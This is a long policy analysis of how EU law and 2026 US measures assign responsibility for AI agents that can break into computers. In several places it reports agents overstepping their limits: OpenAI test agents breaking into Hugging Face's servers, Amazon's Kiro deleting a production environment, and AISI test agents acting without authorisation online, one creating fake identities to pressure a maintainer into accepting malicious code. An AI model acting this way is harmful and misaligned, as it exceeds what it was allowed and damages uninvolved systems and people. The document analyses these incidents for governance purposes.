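Under the EU AI Act, a large AI developer has to consider how its model might harm strangers. A twelve-person testing firm that gives the model a scanner, a list of targets and a client's password has almost no such duty. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) object in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that "only model providers must address such risks" when agents can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. Both work at The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, and their article condenses *Regulating AI Agents*, a longer analysis they wrote with the legal scholar Noam Kolt.

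The case for a gap in the Act runs as follows:

1. The Act's duties to prevent cyber misuse fall on the providers of models with systemic risk.
2. Much of an agent's danger comes from tools, permissions and scale that other people add later.
3. Those people owe no comparable duty unless the agent is on the high-risk list, and hacking agents rarely are.
4. The model provider's duties do not cover what other people add.
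5. For some dangerous agents, therefore, nobody is responsible under the Act for preventing a break-in.

"Responsible" here means having a duty to take precautions. Intruders still commit crimes, and victims can still sue. The claim most open to dispute is that the model provider's duties don't cover what other people add. If that is wrong, the developer is responsible even when the testing firm is not.

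### What other people add to a model

The Act's duties on cyber misuse apply only to models with systemic risk. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, note that people can build agents on smaller models that fall below the computing threshold. Nobody in the supply chain would then owe these duties, however dangerous the agent was. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Csernatoni and Pawlak think some of the most consequential autonomous hacking tools may come from these fields.

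Booz Allen's harness showed that tools can make a model more dangerous, but the tools a builder supplies may matter less now that OpenAI's newest models can make their own.

Permissions and scale are different, because somebody still decides where an agent starts, which passwords it holds and how many copies run. An agent that breaks into 1% of its targets will on average get into one company if its operator sends it against 100, and into ten if the operator sends the same model against 1,000.

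Hacker and Holweg want regulators to give more attention to the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates several agents. This software splits a large job into small tasks, gives each one to a suitable agent, stores what the agents have learned and restarts tasks that fail. It may also pause for a person's approval.

The people who build the coordinating software make choices that affect a break-in, and the model's developer may never see those choices. Splitting a job can hide its purpose from the agents that do the parts, as it did in the spying campaign of 2025. Restarting failed tasks makes a long intrusion more likely to succeed, while pausing before contacting a new address could prevent one.

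Hacker and Holweg also set out the opposing view that an agent typically uses its model's capabilities and adds no fundamentally new ones. This view describes an agent's skill reasonably well but leaves out its choice of target. The same model can attack the clinics' server or the hosting company's server next to it, and the testing firm's list of permitted addresses determines which.

### Why agent providers owe so little

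The high-risk rules depend on what a provider intends its system to do. Faroldi (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, argues that this approach fails for general agents. Assessing a product's risks requires a stable purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses, and some idea of how likely and severe each harm is. But people value a general agent because it will do whatever they need. "Helping users" is too broad a description of its purpose to identify any particular risk, and a narrower description would be inaccurate. The agent can also combine actions in ways its developer never anticipated, and its actions can change how likely a harm is.

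This argument fits a general coding agent well but fits the testing firm's agent poorly, because that agent has a clear purpose (breaking into the systems on a target list) and an obvious misuse (breaking into other systems). Faroldi accepts that risk estimates can still work for agents in sufficiently closed settings. The firm escapes the high-risk rules simply because legislators left security testing off the list of high-risk uses. They could add it without resolving any question about purpose.

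General agents would be harder to add to the high-risk categories. Hacker and Holweg imagine a coding agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops and tablets around the world. A fault in it could affect millions of machines, but the agent fits none of the categories.

High-risk status would help only partly. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, providers of high-risk systems must assess reasonably foreseeable misuse and make their systems resistant to outsiders who try to alter them. The attacks that the Act lists, such as poisoning a model's training data, are mostly attacks on the AI system itself. The companies that run high-risk systems mainly have to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep logs. Gardhouse and colleagues find these duties too limited, since these companies may have the most control over an agent.

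The people who make an agent's tools have even fewer duties. A programmer who maintains the scanner that the testing firm's agent calls is neither a model provider nor a system provider. The Act relies mainly on contracts to make such suppliers cooperate, and only in the supply chains of high-risk systems. This seems right for an ordinary scanner that people also run by hand, but less so for a tool designed to help agents take over networks.

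National authorities have some power over agents outside the high-risk list. They can evaluate an AI system that presents a risk, obtain its documentation and inspect a company's premises without warning. An authority could use these powers once it learned of a dangerous agent, but the agent's provider has no duty to look for the danger beforehand.

### When changing a model makes someone its provider

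The testing firm is unlikely to take on a model provider's duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

The Commission looks mainly at computation to judge whether someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. As an indication, they do if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Developers often keep the amount of training computation secret. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

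Training a model that uses 30 billion parameters per token on 56 trillion tokens takes just over 10²⁵ operations. To become the provider of a modified version, someone would have to train that model on more than 18 trillion further tokens. A hobbyist who trained away its refusals with 100 million tokens of examples would use less than 1/180,000 of that amount. In its answers on general-purpose models, the European Commission says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

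Adding tools takes no training, so under the one-third measure it never makes an agent builder the model's provider. This is not explicit in the guidelines, but Hacker and Holweg read them the same way. Tool calls, prompts and orchestration do not change a model's parameters. Because the one-third measure is only indicative and the guidelines do not bind courts, a regulator could still argue that a powerful scaffold changes a model's systemic risk. The regulator would first have to show that the scaffold modifies the model, but it seems to modify only the system around the model.

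The measure reflects the effort put into a modification better than the danger it creates. A company could become a model's provider by spending heavily to retrain it to be more cautious, but not by giving it exploits and stolen passwords. A short training run on hacking tasks might also greatly increase the danger while staying far below the threshold. Hacker and Holweg would count a modification if an assessment showed a significant change in risk. That would cover more of the dangerous changes, but modifiers would have to do an assessment to find out whether the rules applied to them.

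Still, there are good reasons not to treat every agent builder as a model provider. The testing firm has no access to the developer's training data or parameters and could not evaluate the model as Article 55 requires. The Commission justifies the one-third rule by saying that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller changes, such as a hobbyist removing refusals.

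An agent builder can become a model provider without changing the model. If a developer has clearly ruled out use of its model in the EU, and a company puts an agent built on that model on the EU market, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider. A testing firm that did this could then owe the full systemic-risk duties for a model it had only rented or downloaded.

### What the model's developer can foresee and control

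Developers' duty to assess systemic risk covers how a model is used, and the Code of Practice calls for testing with tools and scaffolds. Under the Commission's guidelines, the assessment continues throughout a model's life, including after release. The Commission strongly advises developers who dispute that their model poses systemic risk to describe the tool use they expect. Developers therefore have to consider agents that other companies build with their models.

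It is unclear how far ahead model makers must look for risks. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the AI Office to explain what a risk assessment must cover when it considers a model's "foreseeable" integration into agents. Faroldi doubts that developers can identify the harms in advance when an agent's possible behaviour is open-ended.

Faroldi is right about particular harms. Nobody could have predicted the route that OpenAI's agents took from a hacking test to Hugging Face's servers. But a developer can still predict that customers will give a model a command line, and that some of them will use it to attack companies. That is enough to decide whether to vet customers or delay a release, but not to decide which addresses the testing firm's agent should be able to contact.

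Faroldi also argues that filters on a model's inputs and outputs are inadequate for agents, because the harm comes from a whole series of actions. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers can examine more than individual requests. Anthropic detected the 2025 spying campaign even though it hadn't built the attackers' scaffold.

A developer that hosts its model can close a customer's account, or demand proof that a target's owner has agreed to a security test. It loses this power when it publishes the model's parameters. Gardhouse and colleagues write that limits on access give a developer no leverage over what customers build once they have the model, which is too strong a claim for hosted models.

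Even with a hosted model, stolen API keys and zero data retention limit what a developer can notice, and attackers can split a job across several developers' models.

The definition of systemic risk also leaves out smaller harms. If the testing firm's agent broke into one booking site by mistake, the break-in would matter a great deal to the site's owner but would be too small to count as a systemic risk. A developer could comply fully with Article 55 and still do nothing about this kind of accident.

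Autonomous attacks need cloud computing, hosting, outside tools and often payment services, and the companies that supply them can cut an attacker off. Csernatoni and Pawlak also want rules on who can get high-risk access to these services, how suppliers detect suspicious use and what legal authority lets someone stop it. Such rules could reach some people who run open-weight models on rented machines, but not those who own the hardware.

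### The Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2 and product liability

Companies other than model developers also have legal duties. The law firm Steptoe stresses in *AI Agents* that agents already fall under extensive EU regulation, including cybersecurity law. Nannini and colleagues examine how agents fall under several of these laws, including the Cyber Resilience Act, the NIS2 Directive on the security of important services and the revised Product Liability Directive.

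| Law | Who has duties | What it mainly protects | What it mostly leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act (applies in full from 11 December 2027) | Manufacturers of software and hardware on the EU market | The product's own security, including repairs to its flaws | Harm done by a secure product, software built for in-house use, non-commercial free software |
| NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, such as energy, health and water | The organisation's networks and services | Most small firms, and strangers whom an agent attacks |
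| Revised Product Liability Directive (for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026) | Manufacturers of defective products, including software | People who suffer injury, damage to private property or loss of private data | Companies' losses, copied data and purely financial harm |

If the testing firm sold its agent as software, the Cyber Resilience Act would require the firm to design the agent securely and fix its flaws. That would make it harder for a criminal to hijack the agent and use it to attack someone else, but the agent could still attack the wrong server without being hijacked.

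The Cyber Resilience Act has only one requirement about harm to other systems, which is that manufacturers must limit the harm their products do to the availability of services on other devices and networks. An agent that overwhelmed the booking site with traffic might breach it, but one that quietly copied the site's customer records probably would not. An agent that customers use only through a website may fall outside the law.

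NIS2 covers companies that manage other organisations' security, but it generally exempts those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover, so it would probably not apply to the testing firm. It would apply to a large chain of clinics, which would have to manage the risks to its networks, including risks from suppliers, and would therefore have a reason to ask what the firm's agent can do. The chain must also limit the effects of security incidents on its customers and on other services. This gives outsiders some protection if an attack comes from the chain's own systems, but only as a by-product of its duty to secure itself.

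Product liability law can compensate people who never bought or used the product. If a defective agent shut down a hospital's equipment and injured a patient, the patient could claim against the agent's manufacturer. The model's developer might also be liable if the defect was in the model. But the law compensates only natural persons, so Hugging Face could not use it to recover the cost of investigating an intrusion. The law covers the destruction or corruption of data, but not the mere copying of someone's private files.

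All three laws can make break-ins less likely or less harmful, but none imposes a general duty to keep an agent out of strangers' computers. Nannini and colleagues advise agent providers to begin by listing everything an agent does to the outside world, every system it connects to and everyone it affects. The testing firm would see from this list that its agent can reach the hosting company. The firm's law-abiding competitors could skip making such a list if they concluded that none of the laws required it.

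### Five cases

The gap is wider in some situations than in others:

| Case | Duties under the AI Act | Other EU law | Who must guard against a break-in at a stranger's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The testing firm sells an agent built on a hosted model | Systemic-risk duties for the model's developer, staff training and transparency for the firm | Cyber Resilience Act if the firm sells the agent as software | The model's developer, for large-scale risks |
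| A hobbyist runs an open-weight model at home | Systemic-risk duties for the model's developer, none for the hobbyist | Almost none | The model's developer, mainly before release |
| The clinic chain runs an agent on its own network | Systemic-risk duties for the model's developer, few for the clinics unless the use is high-risk | NIS2 if the chain is large enough | The model's developer, for large-scale risks, and the clinics indirectly |
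| A developer tests an unreleased model | Disputed | NIS2 if the developer is in a covered sector | Possibly nobody under the AI Act |
| Agents with different owners act together | Each company's own duties | Each company's own duties | Nobody clearly, if the danger comes only from the combination |

The table assumes that the model in the first three cases has systemic risk and is on the EU market. Otherwise, the developer's systemic-risk duties would not apply either.

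The testing firm is the only party that knows which addresses its client has agreed to expose. It can block all others in software, but the AI Act does not require it to. The model's developer can detect a large criminal campaign but would struggle to notice one wrong address in a legitimate test. This is good evidence of a gap in the law, because the party best placed to take an easy precaution has no duty to take it. Fear of prosecution or of losing clients may lead a careful firm to take it anyway.

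A hobbyist who runs an agent at home isn't a "deployer" under the Act, which excludes personal, non-professional use. Removing a model's refusals or adding tools wouldn't make the hobbyist a model provider either. Even if the Commission ordered a recall, copies people had already downloaded would keep working.

The developer's duties therefore have to take effect before release. The Act exempts many publishers of free, open models from some paperwork, but the European Commission's guidelines confirm that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The developer of such a model must still assess what people could do with it, and people predictably remove refusals. A licence can forbid dangerous uses and still count as open-source if the restrictions are proportionate, but a criminal would ignore them.

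New duties on hobbyists would help mainly with careless ones, such as a student practising on a home network, who might follow a rule about limiting an agent's targets. A thief would ignore the rule, so the main policy choice is whether developers should publish the parameters of such capable models.

**The company that uses an agent internally.** Suppose the clinic chain gives an agent an administrator's password and asks it to repair faults on the network. The agent traces a fault to the hosting company and uses a stored password to get into that company's systems. The chain chose the agent's permissions, so it could have prevented this more easily than the model's developer could. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue, rightly in this case, that European rules put too much weight on developers and too little on organisations that run agents.

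Agents can also harm outsiders without breaking into anything. Gardhouse and Oueslati report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. A rule that covered only agents for sale would not apply to a similar accident caused by an agent that a company built for its own staff.

A company can acquire heavier duties by changing what an agent is for. If a water utility took a general agent and made it a safety component of its pumps, Hacker and Holweg interpret the law to mean that the utility would become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then need technical information that only its suppliers have. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the Digital Omnibus requires the original system's provider to share documentation and known limitations, and to give access for testing. The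 provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating in its terms that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

An unreleased model is a hard case because the Act exempts testing before release, but the European Commission's guidelines give the Commission a better answer to OpenAI's possible defences over the Hugging Face attack. The Commission counts a model as existing from the start of its large pre-training run, which gives it its general abilities. It treats anything the same company does to the model afterwards as further development of the same model. On this view, GPT-5.6 Sol with weakened safeguards was still the model that OpenAI sold, and OpenAI owed the systemic-risk duties for it during the test.

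The same reasoning might apply to the unreleased research model that powered most of the agents. If OpenAI had developed it from the same pre-training run as a product on the EU market, the Commission could treat the two as one model. If it came from a separate run, the exemption for research and testing would remain a strong defence. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle how that exemption fits with the Commission's broad view of what counts as one model.

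Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, which can happen before training ends. The Commission would learn from this notice that a powerful model was coming, but not whether the developer had checked that its test machines were offline.

**Agents with several owners.** Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* distinguishes agents that one provider coordinates from agents that interact across companies. The 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board all belonged to OpenAI, so one company could have stopped them. When the agents belong to different companies, there may be no one who can stop them all.

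The testing firm's agent, unable to reach a patient database, might ask the hosting company's customer-service agent for help. The service agent might then pass the request to a third company's agent, which manages passwords and issues a new one. Each agent would have done something its owner permits, but together they would have given an outsider access. Each owner would hold a different part of the record, as would each model's developer if the agents run on different models.

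Testing every combination of agents in advance is impossible. Ten agents can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, even ignoring the order in which they act. Gardhouse and Oueslati note that the Code of Practice acknowledges risks that arise only from interactions but gives no guidance on reducing them. It is unclear whether model developers bear any responsibility for such risks. Gardhouse and colleagues propose that one central body, such as the AI Office, pool the information that companies already report. That could reveal patterns across companies, though usually after the event.

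The claim that some dangerous agents have no responsible party is therefore strongest for the hobbyist after a model's release and for agents with several owners. The claim is too strong for hosted models, because the developer has duties and the means to act on them. But the firm or clinic chain has no duty to prevent the smaller accidents that a developer can't see.

### The Commission's action plan of July 2026

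The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more optimistic about existing law. The Commission calls the EU's rules "robust to technological and threat developments" if governments implement them effectively. It published the plan on 7 July, the day OpenAI resumed the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The plan is mainly about criminals and hostile states that misuse AI.

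The plan has nine main actions. These six bear most directly on hacking agents:

| Measure | Planned date |
|---|---|
| Guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, on AI-powered threats and on using AI safely in security work | From the third quarter of 2026 |
| A "blueprint" for giving European organisations access to AI with advanced hacking skills | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| A secure platform for testing how well AI can defend networks | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
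| A pilot campaign to repair flaws in critical open-source software | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| A competition to develop AI that helps security teams repair flaws | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| A European capacity to evaluate AI models, including their hacking skills | 2027 |

None of these measures creates a new duty for agent providers or deployers. The blueprint would suggest criteria for deciding who gets access to powerful models and prepare for a company or foreign government withdrawing that access. The Commission says it will not introduce new obligations for providers.

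The evaluation capacity would give the AI Office and developers a European alternative to the mostly foreign organisations that test models today. That could improve forecasts of what a model can do inside an agent. But the evaluators would examine only models and developers' safeguards, so the testing firm could still release its agent without anyone checking its target list.

The separate testing platform would let hospitals or power companies try using AI to defend simulated networks. Participants would arrange their own access to models and pay their own costs. The platform is meant to test whether AI works well as a security tool, which the Commission keeps separate from checking compliance with the AI Act.

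The plan may affect organisations that run agents mainly through NIS2. The Commission wants national authorities to consider advanced AI when they supervise essential services, and wants operators of those services to install patches faster. An authority could use existing law to ask a hospital what its agents can access. ENISA's guidance, which would be voluntary, could help the authority decide what to ask.

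The plan does more for potential victims. Under the European Commission's open-source campaign, governments and companies would lend skilled people or AI tools to the maintainers of important free software. Member states could also use the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private security companies, for automated penetration tests. Once a maintainer fixes a flaw and users install the fix, neither a hobbyist's agent nor a spy's can exploit that flaw, even if no duty on a model's developer can reach the agent.

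## Government testing and restricted release of cyber-capable models

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it feared people would misuse the model's ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws. No law required it to. In June the US government ordered its own process for identifying models with advanced hacking skills, and ten days later it used a separate law to cut off access to two newer Anthropic models. These decisions involve a capability threshold, a level of skill above which a model gets special treatment.

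### Who decides that a model is too capable

| Decision | Who makes it | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview | The company | Its own assessment | Only organisations that Anthropic approves can use the model |
| Designation under the US order of 2 June 2026 | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Classified benchmarks | The developer may offer the government early access |
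| The US export directive of 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department | None made public | The developer needs a licence before any foreign national can use the model |
| Systemic-risk classification under the EU AI Act | The law's presumption, or the European Commission | Mainly training computation | The developer must assess and reduce large-scale risks |

Only the EU publishes a numerical threshold, and that number doesn't measure hacking skill.

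A threshold can be fixed or relative. A fixed threshold might cover any model that can complete a particular cyber range. Testers can apply it easily, but it soon goes out of date. By December 2026, a threshold set at Mythos Preview's level in April would have covered an open-weight model that anyone can download.

A relative threshold depends on how much a new model adds to what attackers can already get. This fits the purpose of restricting release, since withholding a skill that is freely available protects nobody. But the threshold could let the danger grow without limit, because each model may add only a little to the one before.

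### The order of 2 June 2026

According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, President Donald Trump rejected a stronger draft of the order on 21 May, hours before the planned signing. He reportedly did so after David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, raised concerns. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the final version cut the period for voluntary review from 90 days to 30. Some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines before they can be sold. Both the draft and the final order rule out such a system, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

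The main provisions are in Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) had 60 days, until 1 August, to carry them out.

The agencies must develop classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They share the results with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

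The NSA's director decides whether a model meets the threshold for designation, after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA and others. The NSA both defends government networks and spies on foreign ones, so the director judges whether a model is dangerous while leading an agency that wants to use it.

Developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can let the government use it for up to 30 days before they share it with "other trusted partners". Sharing with those partners may come well before a public launch, though press accounts often describe the period as 30 days before release. The order sets no minimum time between the two, so a developer could release the model to the public a day after giving it to selected partners.

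The government and the developer can together choose trusted partners to get a covered model early, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or list any conditions one must meet.

**No licensing.** Nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

A developer that ignores a designation therefore breaks no rule in the order. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes an objection from Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is right about models already on sale, because the NSA can test those without the developer's help. It can hardly assess an unreleased model that the developer does not share. The label could still matter commercially, for instance if insurers or foreign governments treated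 a covered model as dangerous. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so it gives a developer no way to appeal.

Section 2 directs agencies to make cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate", easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain. Cheap attacks threaten these organisations most, though a utility with no security staff may benefit little from a powerful model. The section also sets up a voluntary clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Section 4 directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

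### What the government had put in place by December 2026

The government was already testing models before the order. In May, CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told ABC 17 News that the centre lacked the staff and computing power that large companies have for rigorous testing.

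The order gave the NSA the decisive role. It doesn't name CAISI, although the agencies must consult the Commerce Department, which runs the centre. Later in June, Senator Budd wrote about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). If the reports were accurate, the public was losing a source of test results just as secret testing began.

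On 3 August the White House said the voluntary framework was complete. It would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with company staff. They also told major developers that the testing programme would exclude open-weight models, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

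Later that month Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" on the market. He did not name any companies or say whether any had shared an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy on government computers or testing the security of classified networks. Kosiba's remarks therefore don't show that the pre-release programme had begun.

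The framework remains secret. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit over the secrecy in early September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project reached an agreement with the administration that month, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed the range of models the framework covers among the unknowns.

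### The export directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either of its newly released models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* identifies the legal basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies". The bureau used an "is informed" letter, which applies to a particular company rather than the whole industry.

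US export law can apply even when nothing leaves the country. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export", so the directive could cover a French engineer on a work visa in California. An online service can't easily separate such users from Americans. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

The government was concerned about a possible jailbreak of the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had given it no detailed written support. Outsiders can't judge who was right without knowing what the jailbreak allowed. If it gave ordinary customers most of the model's hacking ability, an urgent response was reasonable. But nearly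 every model has some jailbreak, so if the existence of one were enough to justify a suspension, almost any model could be suspended.

The restriction lasted 18 days. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic in a letter of 30 June that a licence was "no longer required". In July the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Defense One reports that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute, a side effect that the lack of review may explain.

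The June order had not ruled out such a step. Its clause rejecting licensing begins "Nothing in this section", so it applies only to that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Conner calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system, and the directive makes that description more plausible. A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary programme now knows that a different department can suspend its product almost immediately.

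The directive also affected agents. If the imaginary testing firm's agent ran on Fable 5, it stopped working when Anthropic disabled the model, even if the firm had followed every rule. The firm could have switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available, or to an open-weight model. A government can therefore stop agents by restricting the hosted model they run on, but this affects careful and careless users alike and lasts only until they change models.

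### The accord of 29 September 2026

After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems, Trump met technology executives at the White House. The resulting White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI) carries the signatures of executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

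1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its designers intend) during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

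The companies also promised to work to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Because the controls apply during training, they would cover the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, whereas the EU AI Act may not.

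"Unintended" is ambiguous. When a criminal directs an agent to rob a hospital, the agent does what its user intended but not what its developer intended. The promise clearly covers break-ins that nobody ordered, and less clearly covers misuse by customers. It does not bind the testing firm, because the firm did not sign it.

The accord has no legal force, but its text leaves open the possibility that governments might eventually turn the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. He also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

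An outside auditor is better than a company checking itself, but the auditor's reports go to the company's own board, so others outside the company may never learn of a failed control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the June order, argues for replacing "institutional faith" with verifiable evidence.

### How companies restrict their own models

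Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain critical software so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers did. ABC 17 News reports that Anthropic limited the model to approved organisations, was not yet comfortable releasing it publicly, and briefed senior US officials on what it could do.

OpenAI has offered its most advanced models to vetted bodies at every level of government, with the aim of "getting ahead of AI-enabled threats". But governments have not always received a model first. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on public sale in July and made it available to federal customers through its government-approved enterprise service in August.

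Both companies vet organisations, which is easier than vetting each use. A software foundation, for example, has a name, an address and a reputation to lose. The twelve-person testing firm also legitimately needs a strong model, but a programme that approves only well-known organisations will probably exclude it and many other small firms that test clinics and local utilities.

Vetting also does not stop someone who steals an approved customer's access, as criminals have done with API keys. A restricted model is an attractive target, but it has few authorised users, so there are fewer accounts to steal.

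Holding back one model also has less effect when competitors sell something similar. Nextgov reports that since April, developers have regularly introduced models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview.

### Voluntary testing in Britain

Britain also relies on developers to submit their models voluntarily. AISI can measure the full hacking ability of a closed model only if the company provides a version without safeguards. A company that expected a bad result could delay or refuse.

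AISI publishes much more than the American programme, including its own failures. In August it disclosed that agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities and tried to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real harm. Because testing can cause the kind of incident it is meant to help prevent, any law requiring more tests should also set standards for isolating the testers' machines.

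The export directive also showed that Britain can lose access to American companies' models through a decision in which it has no say. AISI's British staff are foreign nationals under US law, so the directive's terms would have required a licence for them to use Mythos 5. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether foreign governments can become trusted partners under the June order.

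### Does restricted access buy enough time?

The main argument for restricting a model's release is that defenders can use the model before attackers can. Attackers can't later exploit the flaws that defenders fix in that period. Glasswing's low number of recorded fixes weakens this argument but doesn't refute it, because slow patching is also a reason to give maintainers more time.

How much of a head start software maintainers get depends mostly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which has recently been about four to seven months. If maintainers get a new closed model today and an open-weight equivalent appears in five months, they have a five-month head start. If the government first takes its 30 days and the open-weight release date stays the same, the head start shrinks to about four months. Early government testing can therefore conflict with early access for defenders.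 The agencies could avoid most of this conflict by giving maintainers access at the same time as the government, but the order gives the government access first.

Checks before release also matter most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a copy that people have already downloaded. The White House excluded them anyway. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, wants the world to adopt American open-source AI, and the administration argues that open models cut costs, help researchers and let organisations keep sensitive data on their own machines. These are good reasons to permit open models, but they don't justify exempting them from testing. The exclusion may do little harm for now, because the open-weight models with the strongest hacking skills come from Chinese companies that could ignore an American programme. It would do more harm if the administration succeeded in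 making American open-weight models competitive.

Keeping the tests secret is easier to justify than keeping the rules around them secret. If the NSA published its benchmarks, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn which weaknesses the agency worries about. Publishing the rules on confidentiality, eligibility and the choice of partners would reveal much less. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that only a select group of companies will know the framework's details. The June order neither requires nor forbids the White House to publish the framework.

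The secrecy favours companies that have already seen the rules, which include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Start-ups that haven't seen the framework can't plan releases around its thresholds. The choice of trusted partners creates a similar advantage, because a bank with early access can repair its systems months before a competitor.

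### Proposals for mandatory testing

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law for the leading AI developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei does not support a general pause.

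Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". The charge is that large companies want rules that their smaller rivals can't afford. The tests themselves are unlikely to put smaller companies at a disadvantage, since a typical run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost a few hundred dollars, far less than the cost of training a frontier model. Resident evaluators and months of waiting would cost far more, and a company with large revenues could bear those costs more easily than a new one. Amodei's plan reduces the problem by covering only frontier developers, but a start-up that reached the frontier would have to meet all the requirements at once.

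The objection applies at least as well to the present system. Large companies can see a secret framework that their smaller rivals can't, and they help the government choose who gets early access. Under a published law, every developer would at least know what it had to do. Anthropic may well benefit from Amodei's proposal, but that isn't evidence that voluntary testing works.

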